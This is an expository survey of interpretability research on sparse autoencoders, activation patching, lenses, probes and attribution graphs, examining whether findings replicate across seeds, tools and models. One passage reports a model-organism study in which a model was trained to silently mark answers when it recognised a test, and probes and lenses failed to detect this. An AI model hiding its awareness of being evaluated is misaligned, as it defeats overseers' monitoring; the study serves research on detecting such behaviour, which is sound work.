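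Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found another problem with the usual score, which mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with other components. Suppose that restoring head A adds 0.1 to the score while head B is corrupted, and 0.8 while B is clean. An experimenter who patches one head at a time will see only the 0.1 and may discard A. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, such interactions hid some heads and exaggerated the importance of others. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest measuring the interactions and treating them as a warning that a conclusion may depend on the prompts or that a ranking of single components may be incomplete.

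None of these proposals has become binding. Barez and colleagues offer their own framework with five dimensions of evaluation, and describe the field's scope and standards as "still evolving". Researchers have agreed on an operation, a way to normalise its effect and many of its pitfalls, which is perhaps half of a shared procedure, but they have not agreed on a research object.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes a common statistical treatment for claims that a high-level algorithm matches the network and claims about a component's effect on the network's behaviour. Both kinds of claim require the researcher to specify the population of interventions to average over. A group looking for algorithms and a group looking for important components could both adopt this standard and check each other's error bars, much as Abraham, Lorentz and Einstein could all use the same measurements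 of the electron.

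## Controlled tests of sparse autoencoders

Researchers can patch an attention head without deciding what a feature is, but to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) they have to choose which ways of dividing up an activation the training will favor. SAEs are therefore a better place to look for agreement about a research object. If a network really contains the features that an SAE lists, the list should stay much the same when someone retrains the SAE with a different random seed or a larger dictionary. Several groups published tests of this in 2025 and 2026 and found that the list changes quite a lot.

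### How an SAE works

SAEs are an attempt to undo superposition. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, and a case with three properties and only two numbers shows how that could work. Give the properties these directions:

$$a = (1, 0), \qquad b = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad c = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

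The reading of an activation $h$ is its dot product with each direction, with negative results replaced by zero. If only the first property is present, then $h = a$, the products are 1, −½ and −½, and the reading is $(1, 0, 0)$, which is exactly right. If the first two are present, then $h = a + b$ and the reading is $(½, ½, 0)$, which has the right properties at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out, so $h$ is $(0,0)$ and none of them can be recovered.

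So superposition works only when few properties are present at once. It is reasonable to guess that language meets this condition, since most sentences have nothing to do with coffee or the Golden Gate Bridge. Neuroscientists used a similar idea in the 1990s to explain what cells in the visual cortex respond to.

An SAE has to find such directions without knowing them in advance. Its encoder uses one set of directions to turn $h$ into the long list of latents $f$, and its decoder uses another, with one column for each latent, to turn the list back into the approximation $\hat{h}$. Training adjusts both to reduce a loss, which in the original design is

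$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for a smaller sum. Shrinking every latent and enlarging the decoder's columns to compensate would lower the second term without making the latents sparser, so developers fix the length of each column at 1. The penalty also weakens the latents that ought to be active. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest latents for each activation.

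Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on 768-dimensional activations from one layer of GPT-2 small. Their dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, but each SAE used only about 35 to 44 latents per activation on average.

### What to count as one feature

The loss rewards only accuracy and sparsity, regardless of what the rest of the model does with the activation, so it can favour a description that the model doesn't use.

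Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, and use only the "blue square" latent. Suppose blue is the direction $(1,0)$ and square is $(0,1)$, so that a blue square is $(1,1)$. The six-latent SAE reconstructs it with two latents of strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. The nine-latent SAE uses one latent in the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ with strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the nine-latent SAE has the lower loss. But if a later layer responds to blue things of any shape, "blue" is the more natural unit.

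By choosing the dictionary's width and sparsity, the researcher partly decides in advance whether a blue square is one feature or two. Six latents are too few to give each of the nine combinations its own latent, and with $k = 1$ the six-latent dictionary can't reconstruct a blue square at all.

The same thing happens in real models, where researchers call it feature splitting. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, recount an example from Anthropic's 2024 study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE with about a million latents had one latent for San Francisco, an SAE with 4 million had two, and an SAE with 34 million had eleven.

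A related problem, absorption, makes latents harder to trust as detectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that start with L. If the dictionary also has a latent for "lion", the general latent may not activate on that word, because the "lion" latent can also supply the "starts with L" part of the activation, and training favours using one latent over two. Similarly, a general latent for refusal could fail to activate on a request about picking locks because a more specific latent had absorbed that case. A researcher who saw the low value would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't recognised the request as one to refuse.

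To test whether a large enough dictionary converges on the true features, Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing something. If the error grows, the smaller SAE already had that information and now includes it twice. In the dictionary of 1,536 latents, they found 657 that resembled nothing in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and every later increase in size also added new latents.

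The larger dictionaries had the opposite problem. Leask and colleagues trained a second, much smaller SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of an existing one. The second SAE split many latents into meaningful parts. For example, it split the latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent out of five, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

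This shows that many latents can be divided, but a divisible latent could still function as a unit in the model. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique, complete and indivisible set of features exists. They advise trying several widths and using whichever suits the task, which is sensible for engineers but makes the list of features depend on the task.

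Some features may not be single directions at all. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the months of the year form a ring in the activations of a model called Mistral-7B, and that moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. A ring needs two dimensions, while each latent has one direction. If a feature fills $d$ dimensions, has size $t$, and the SAE may use only $k$ latents for it, with $k$ less than $d$, then the number of latents needed to keep the error below a small $\varepsilon$ is at least

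$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the error. For a ring and a single active latent the exponent is 1, so halving the permitted error doubles this minimum. If the SAE may use two latents at a time, two are enough for a perfect reconstruction, but the penalty in the original loss still favours adding more, for the same reason that it favours blue squares. (Dalili and Mahdavi don't claim this for TopK SAEs.)

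Dalili and Mahdavi propose an SAE whose dictionary consists of groups of directions. It suffered less from absorption than ordinary SAEs, but in comparisons on GPT-2 it reconstructed activations less accurately. Adopting it also means changing one's view of what a feature is. In an ordinary SAE, Dalili and Mahdavi identified 77 latents that responded to the names of months, and the top twelve supplied only 28% of the activity. In the new SAE, eight groups responded to the names of months, and the top two supplied 67%.

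### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, to pair every latent in the first SAE with a different latent in the second so that the average similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They did the pairing once for the encoder and once for the decoder, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least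 0.7 in each.

By this measure the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

These percentages depend on the threshold. Suppose that two tiny SAEs have five latents each, and the matched pairs have these cosines:

| Pair | Cosine | Shared at 0.7? | Shared at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
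| 3 | 0.74 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.41 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.22 | No | No |

At a cosine threshold of 0.7, 60% of the SAEs' latents match, and at 0.9, 40% do. The average cosine is 0.65. All three figures are correct, but each alone could give a reader quite a different impression. A threshold of 0.7 is fairly generous, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In the real data, most pairs were either very similar or very dissimilar, so the exact threshold probably matters less there than in this example.

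Some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model's description of it predicted very well where it would be active, but the closest latent in the other SAE was for odd characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would not have known that a latent for these citations could be found.

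This can happen because the loss has many local minima, where no small change to the SAE would lower the loss. Training stops in one of them, and the starting point influences which. Two SAEs in different minima may perform about equally well, and the loss would then give a researcher no reason to prefer one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns of this in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

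### Could each SAE be sampling a larger set of real features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to decompose the activations, but that we shouldn't treat it as a list of the features the model actually uses. A more optimistic reading is that a model may have far more features than any SAE has latents. Each SAE would then find some of them, and two SAEs could differ considerably without either being wrong.

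If this were right and every feature were equally likely to turn up, we could estimate the total number of features the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, from the share of fish in a second catch that were also in the first. An overlap of 42% between two dictionaries of 32,768 features each would suggest a total of about 78,000.

The simple version of this fails, though. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs in all. If each one caught a given feature with a probability of 0.42, independently of the others, the chance that a latent in one SAE would be missing from all the other eight would be

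$$0.58^8 \approx 0.013$$

or about 1%. They found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE.

The idea holds only if some features are much easier to find than others, so that every SAE finds the common ones and each finds a different handful of the rare ones. This is quite plausible. The latents that fired most often in one of the nine SAEs tended to be the ones that all the others shared, although there were many exceptions. But if a model has a nearly endless supply of rare features, the theory is compatible with almost any amount of overlap, so overlap is not evidence for it. Paulo and Belrose found, for instance, that wider dictionaries overlapped less. They should have overlapped more if there were a fixed number of features, all equally easy to find, but if many features are rare, overlap could rise or fall as dictionaries get wider.

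A better test would use data with planted features. In the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) generated artificial activations from 80 known directions and trained SAEs with 160 latents on them. The latents matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but they matched the latents of another SAE with an average of only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, each SAE had several good candidates for the same feature, and different runs ended up with different ones. When the SAEs had 80 latents for 800 true directions, the averages fell to 0.75 with the true directions and 0.60 between SAEs.

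So two SAEs can disagree even though both are nearly right, which means that seed-dependence doesn't prove latents are artifacts of the method. But this doesn't show that the latents in Pythia or Llama are real, because nobody knows the true directions in those models, or whether their features are directions at all.

### Can training make the dictionaries agree?

Song and colleagues also dispute that the instability is unavoidable. In their best results on Pythia 160M, the matched latents of independently trained TopK SAEs had an average cosine of 0.80. Like the 0.65 in the example above, this is an average, not the share of latents that matched. About 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. In a rough comparison, that share is well above what Paulo and Belrose found for the same model, even allowing for their stricter definition.

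The latents in similar pairs also seemed to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents in a pair and rate from 1 to 10 how alike the descriptions were. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.28, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.71. Common latents were again the most stable. The average cosine was 0.96 in the most frequent group and 0.51 in the rarest. This is unfortunate for safety researchers, because some of the behaviour they worry about is rare.

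Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the original penalty than with TopK, but Song and colleagues found TopK and a close variant to be the most consistent. The two groups studied different parts of the model. Song and colleagues used half as many latents, which should increase overlap, but also much less training data, which should reduce it. They also tried several settings for each design and kept the one that gave the most consistent dictionaries. I think this tuning most likely explains the disagreement, so their 0.80 is evidence of what careful tuning can achieve, not of how consistent a typical SAE is.

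They have a theoretical argument for TopK as well. Suppose that every activation is built from exactly $k$ directions, that no activation can be built from $k$ directions in two different ways, and that the SAE reconstructs the data perfectly. Given enough varied data, any two such SAEs must then have the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents. For a dictionary of $d$ latents, the theorem asks for

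$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

suitable examples. With 16 latents and $k = 3$ that is already 940,800. Song and colleagues came close to perfect recovery in that case with only 50,000, so the requirement is stricter than it has to be. But no real SAE reconstructs a language model's activations perfectly, and nobody knows that exactly $k$ directions are present in each, so the theorem can't guarantee that a real dictionary is the only one.

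Sparse autoencoders could learn the same latents in every training run and still fail to separate simple properties. If the loss favours nine combinations, such as "blue square", over the three colours and three shapes that make them up, every run might well find the same nine. Song and colleagues accept that consistency comes before the question of whether the units are complete or indivisible and doesn't answer it. They still think consistency matters, because researchers who label a dictionary by hand want the labels to apply after the next training run, and because a circuit built from unstable latents is hard for others to check.

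### SAEs for models that have learned nothing

Nobody can check a real dictionary against the true features, so researchers usually judge it by how accurately it reconstructs activations and whether people can make sense of its latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a dictionary could do well on these measures when the model had learned nothing.

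One test compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on copies of those models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers of a similar size. For a sample of 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of each latent based on texts that activated it. The language model then used only the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were the ones that activated the latent. If it can do this, the description must capture something about when the latent is active.

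The scrambled models often scored close to the trained ones, especially when the models were large. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word. Scores then fell almost to the level of guessing, so the test can detect when there is nothing to describe.

An SAE can find orderly latents in a scrambled model because the text going in is orderly. Suppose that the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of properties of which only a few are present. If a random layer multiplies it by some matrix $W$, the result is

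$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is the same sparse list $z$ with new directions. The SAE can still recover it, and a person can still recognise the properties. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that a random network can make its input look sparser than it was, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

They don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and one of their own measures points the other way. For each latent they looked at how its activity was spread over different tokens and calculated the entropy,

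$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is token $i$'s share. A latent that responds only to "coffee" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract latents. In scrambled models it stayed low, so most of those latents were probably tracking one or a few particular tokens. Earlier researchers had also managed to tell trained from random models in the case of very small transformers and of models that play chess.

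The experiment undermines a common inference from "we can describe these latents" to "the model learned these features". Two laboratories could each train an SAE and find thousands of sensible latents that mostly reflect the structure of English. This fits Hacking's worry about self-vindication, because the descriptions and their scores developed along with SAEs, while random models originated independently. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) continues this line of work by testing whether SAEs beat random baselines.

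### The coffee latent and the coffins

Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat the best-known demonstration of SAEs, in which Anthropic's researchers extracted millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet and used some of them to steer it. Outsiders can't look inside Claude, so the team used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Scope, the public suite from Fudan University. They therefore had to assume that similar methods find similar things in different models.

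Ronge and colleagues adopted a two-part test of whether a latent represents a concept. The latent should be active when the concept appears in the input, and changing the latent should change the concept's role in the output. Latent 9463 in layer 18, with the automatic description "mentions of coffee and related terms", did well on both parts. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly the more a sentence had to do with coffee. Llama ordinarily completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but completed it with coffee when they turned the latent up.

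The basic result held up with another company's model and another laboratory's SAEs. Other latents, however, did not match their descriptions. One in layer 29, described as "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". When researchers turned it down and asked Llama to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent evidently tracked the letters "coff", which would explain both its activity and its effects. Testing it only on texts about coffee would not have revealed the error.

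They also found five latents about coffee in layer 18 alone. To see whether these were finer divisions of one concept, they wrote ten terms to suit each description, such as "Urban roast bar" for the latent about cafés. For three of the five lists, another latent responded more strongly than the intended one. The latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" by itself.

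Steering was just as sensitive to the settings used. Turning up a tennis latent a little changed Llama's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and turning it up further changed it to tennis. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand and don't estimate how common the failures are. Many of the failures may also come from the descriptions, which a language model wrote after looking at a sample of texts. The label "the letters coff" would have been accurate, though the latent still wouldn't be very useful. Their SAEs were also far smaller than Anthropic's largest. Still, Ronge and colleagues argue, I think rightly, that a method intended for safety should worry us if a few people can easily find such faults. An auditor who reduced the activation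 of a latent labeled "deception" would need to know that it responded to deception and not just to some of the letters in the word.

### What a public suite adds

Because Llama Scope is public, anyone can look up latent 9463 and check what Ronge and colleagues report about it. A laboratory that trained its own SAE on the same model would first have to work out which of its latents, if any, matched latent 9463. A shared dictionary removes that step, and when one user finds a mistake in it, every other user can avoid that mistake.

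Researchers who use the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) are all looking through one microscope, in Hacking's sense, so their agreement can't show that another dictionary would contain the same latents. Suppose ten laboratories download an SAE for Llama 3 8B like the ones Paulo and Belrose trained, and all find a certain latent active on the same texts. If they picked the latent at random, the chance that a retrained SAE would contain a match is about 30%. The chance is probably somewhat higher if they picked it because it was easy to interpret, since those latents tended to be more stable. The laboratories' agreement doesn't raise the chance, because all ten multiplied the same numbers by the same matrix.

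Even separate SAEs from one suite may not be independent. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers of that suite and reported good agreement. Paulo and Belrose think this agreement probably depended on the common seed. Reusing a seed produces consistent dictionaries, but their consistency then reflects the starting point as well as the model.

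Gemma Scope 2 also includes SAEs that differ only in their random seed, so a user can check whether a latent in one has a counterpart in another before basing an argument on it. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the failure modes of SAEs, along with splitting, absorption and latents that never fire. Researchers seem to agree more about these pitfalls than about what a latent is.

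If two laboratories use the same public suite of sparse autoencoders, they mean the same column of the same matrix when they write about latent 9463. One may still think it is Llama's concept of coffee, while the other expects that training with a different random seed would have divided coffee among the latents differently.

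## Comparisons across instruments, models and laboratories

If latent 9463 is Llama's concept of coffee, a tool that works on different principles should be able to find it, and other models may well have something like it. Interpretability researchers have made such comparisons, much as Hacking's biologists did with their two microscopes. The researchers agree most about a few components that anyone can recognise in a new model with a simple test, and much less about features.

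### Probes and autoencoders on known concepts

Researchers train probes on activations from labelled examples, such as sentences marked cheerful or gloomy, but train SAEs without labels. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They wrote a grammar that generated 382,884 sentences and set each one's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, so they knew these concepts in advance. They could also make two concepts correlate, for example by making most sentences about science cheerful, to test whether a probe or SAE would confuse them.

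They first measured how closely each tool's output tracked each concept in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Probes did much better than SAEs, as expected, since probes are trained on the labels. Most methods got worse once the correlation between two concepts passed 0.5. A typical latent responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A classifier restricted to a few latents kept improving noticeably until it could use at least ten. An SAE may therefore have ten or more directions for positive sentiment, which a probe represents with one.

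Even if both tools had scored perfectly, they might not have found the same direction. Suppose the activation is always $h = (x, x)$, where $x$ is 1 for cheerful sentences and −1 for gloomy ones. A probe that reads only the first number and a latent that reads only the second both track the sentiment exactly, yet their directions are at right angles. To tell which direction the model uses, someone has to change one number without changing the other.

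Mueller and colleagues therefore steered the models with the SAE latents and calculated

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{size of the change in the target concept}}{\text{sum of the sizes of the changes in unrelated concepts}}$$

For the standard SAE on Pythia-70M, selectivity averaged 0.30, and the best latent reached 0.89. If eight unrelated values go into the sum, a score of 0.30 means that they moved, on average, about 0.4 times as far as the target. This is less interference than the score suggests, but still a lot. Steering with two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the latents hardly interacted, although each changed several concepts.

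They also used different rules to choose latents for detection and for steering, because earlier work had found that the latents that detect a concept in the input differ from those that produce it in the output. Two researchers could therefore have good reasons to pick different latents as "the sentiment latent".

The experiment covers only four concepts in rather artificial sentences. It also uses probes on the final layer to evaluate the steering, so the steering results depend on the probes' accuracy. The probes were accurate on ordinary activations, but the steering set a latent to five times its highest value in the training data, and the probes might be wrong about activations that far from normal.

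### The Jacobian lens and its rivals

The logit lens multiplies an activation from the middle of a model by $W_U$, the matrix that the model uses at the end to score every possible next token. This works only if the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed the Jacobian lens to correct for the difference. They work out how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ would change the final activations at that token and later ones, and average the answer over a thousand texts:

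$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the token whose activation changes, and $t'$ is that position or a later one. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, so researchers don't have to guess a direction's label, as they do with an SAE latent. The basic form of the lens misses concepts that take more than one token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

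The averaging can also mislead. Suppose a direction makes the word "fake" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half. These effects average to zero, so the lens shows nothing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) warns that the average mixes positions where the model does very different things, and that some of these positions point to tokens that the activation does not represent.

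*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares three tools on the same 29 wrong answers from Minerva-7B, to see whether each could detect the right answer inside the model. The Jacobian lens detected it in 25 cases, the logit lens in 21 and a linear probe in 14. The two lenses disagreed on only four cases, all in favour of the Jacobian lens. If the lenses were equally good, a split this one-sided would still occur one time in eight, so the difference could easily be chance. Their agreement on the other cases is also weak evidence, since both lenses end with the same multiplication by $W_U$.

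The probe scored lower partly because the comparison used layers 19 to 29, while the probe was most accurate at layer 10. At that layer it detected 18 of the right answers, and its shortfall was no longer statistically significant. The tools differed more clearly in interventions. In 25 cases where the model had suppressed the right answer, removing the probe's direction never restored that answer, while removing a direction for the wrong answer's token restored it 11 times.

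Some different kinds of tools have given matching results. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, wrote pairs of prompts in which only one prompt made the model face a certain kind of uncertainty, and neither named that kind. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and read the difference through the Jacobian lens. The direction for ambiguity gave "ambiguous" and "ambiguity", the one for conflicting evidence gave "controversial" and "contentious", and the one for missing information gave "cannot" and "unable". Neither tool had been tuned to the other, so this is one of the better pieces of evidence that two tools can detect the same thing in a model. Braun and colleagues call it a preliminary check, though, and a full test would count how often such differences come out as unrelated words.

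Different tools can also fail at the same task. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested whether any tool could detect that a model had recognised a test without mentioning it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention this in its written reasoning. They tried ten probes, 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens, and Activation Oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation. None reliably predicted whether the sign would appear.

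That looks bad for all three kinds of tool, but the problem may lie partly in the sign itself. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate of § on a set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 94.3%, so the sign does respond to the idea of a test. Without that hint, it appeared on 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and on 0.2% of answers to a set of staged workplace scenarios. In 13.5% of those scenarios, the original model had remarked that someone might be testing it. It never said this about the exam questions, though it often noted that they looked like test questions. The model may therefore be using § to mark questions that look like an exam. Donnelly and colleagues also built their tools on the original model, and the extra training may have shifted the directions that the tools detect.

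### How different the tools really are

Most of these tools are closer relatives than their names suggest. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, wrote four of them as one calculation,

$$z = \sigma(hD)$$

where each column of $D$ is a direction and each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature. An SAE learns $D$ from activations, the logit lens copies it from the model's output matrix, the tuned lens adjusts that copy by training, and a probe has a single column learned from labels. So all four would describe Mistral-7B's ring of months as a set of straight lines.

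Bhalla and colleagues tested the four tools by using them to steer four models on 210 open-ended prompts. The lenses did best on simple, concrete topics. The researchers think this is probably because probes learn accidental correlations and people or models often mislabel SAE latents. A wrong label can make two tools' results seem to conflict even when both tools have identified the same direction.

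Neither an Activation Oracle nor the patching of a whole attention head relies on the assumption that features are directions, so agreement between an Activation Oracle and an SAE would be stronger evidence than agreement between two lenses.

### Released models as standard specimens

Comparisons across models require models that everyone can examine, ideally at every stage of training. EleutherAI's Pythia suite, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released in 2023, contains 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on public text in the same order, and each has 154 checkpoints. A researcher who finds a circuit in the finished model can check earlier versions to see when it appeared. After the first thousand training steps, the checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, so she will miss anything that appears and disappears between two of them. The Allen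 Institute for AI releases checkpoints, training data and code for its OLMo models, so researchers can trace a behaviour to the text that may have caused it.

Findings from one trained model may not hold if the model is trained again from different random numbers. Sellam and colleagues therefore released the MultiBERTs in 2021, a set of 25 versions of the language model BERT that differ only in their random seeds. In 2025 van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues did the same for Pythia with the PolyPythias, which add nine new runs at each of five small model sizes. Training mostly went through the same phases whatever the seed, but a few runs were outliers. A researcher who studied only an outlier could have mistaken its peculiarities for general features of Pythia.

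Researchers also tend to study the same few models because public models and SAEs are available to them. Mueller and colleagues used Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B because public SAEs already existed for them, and researchers studying circuits often use GPT-2 small. A finding that holds in all three might still be true only of small models. Larger models are more expensive to study, and researchers outside the companies that build the largest ones usually can't examine them.

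### What recurs from one model to another

The best-established recurring component is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Mr Dursley" and reaches "Mr" again, the head attends to the word that followed the first "Mr" and copies it. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that these heads form early in training in models of many sizes, just as the models become much better at using earlier text.

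Anyone can look for an induction head in a new transformer by feeding it a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measuring how much each head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The test works regardless of which layer the head is in or which company trained the model. Researchers who use it share a research object because they can decide whether two findings concern the same thing. Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study in three chapters of their survey, on extracting features, circuits and how models learn. Induction heads play much the same role there as the pendulum does for Kuhn's physics students.

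Later work has questioned how much induction heads explain. Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models in 2025 and found that learning a task from a few examples depended mainly on another kind of head, especially in larger models. Many heads of that other kind had started as induction heads. Researchers who disagree about what induction heads do for the model can still agree on which heads they mean.

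The resemblance is looser for whole circuits. In 2024 Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed several circuits, including the one that chooses between "Mary" and "John", through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities and the kinds of component behind them appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes stopped performing their function and other heads began performing it, but the algorithm stayed the same. Whether a circuit persisted through such a change therefore depends on whether it is identified by its particular heads or by its algorithm.

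Single neurons rarely recur from one model to another. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models with different seeds in 2024, using 100 million tokens of text, and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another model. One group of these recurring neurons seemed to adjust how confident the model was without favouring any particular word, and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues later found neurons that do this in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Despite the low percentage, the models may still represent the same things, since two models could share a direction but spread it over different neurons.

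SAE latents seem to recur more often. In 2024, Lan and colleagues paired latents from different models by which texts activated them, and found that the relations among the paired latents were also similar across models. The models' nearly identical designs and training text could explain this similarity. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested the role of design the same year by comparing a Pythia transformer with Mamba, a language model that has no attention heads. They found counterparts for most latents and a version of the induction circuit.

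But both of those models were trained on the same text, which could still explain the resemblance. Heap and colleagues' scrambled models also had orderly latents, which suggests that some latents would match even if neither model had learned anything. A study comparing SAE latents across models therefore needs to show that trained models match better than scrambled ones.

Two laboratories that find the same circuit are studying a shared object, even if the circuit appears in both models because they were trained on the same internet text. The reason for the similarity matters more for how far the finding extends, since a model trained on other data or by another method might not have that circuit.

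Recognising a shared algorithm can be difficult even in tiny networks. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of reordering five objects. They described a single family of algorithms, although different training runs produced different members of it. Stander and colleagues then described another algorithm in networks trained on the same problem. The field now had two explanations of the same kind of network, and studying more networks would not have settled the matter. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later proposed a fuller account that brought the two descriptions closer together.

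### Five organisations and one method

The largest comparison between laboratories concerns a method called the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced at Anthropic in March 2025. They replace a model's MLPs with transcoders and then trace, for a single prompt, how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the answer. If latent $i$ has strength $f_i$ and writes along direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ reads along direction $e_j$ at the same token, the direct contribution is roughly

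$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Many of the graphs use cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and write to all later ones. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce goes into error nodes. A researcher then removes the weak links and tries to interpret the rest.

In May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making such graphs. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own versions. In August, researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Decode published a joint account of their findings, as Lin (2025) reported in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

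Much of the original work carried over to smaller models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma 2 2B, given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", first activated latents for Texas and then latents for saying "Austin". Some paths went straight from Dallas to Austin. Llama 3.2 1B had latents that mark the ends of clauses, and changing them altered how the model continued "Because the suspect changed the file". Cross-layer transcoders did better than single-layer ones in both GPT-2 and Llama.

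Addition was the most instructive failure. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found evidence that models place numbers on a helix and add them by combining angles. On a circle of ten positions, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The sum is 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The attribution graphs showed latents that worked like entries in a lookup table, each responding to a particular combination of inputs, with no sign of a helix. Both methods give the right digit, so the model's answer can't show which description is better. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the transcoders explain the discrepancy, because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry.

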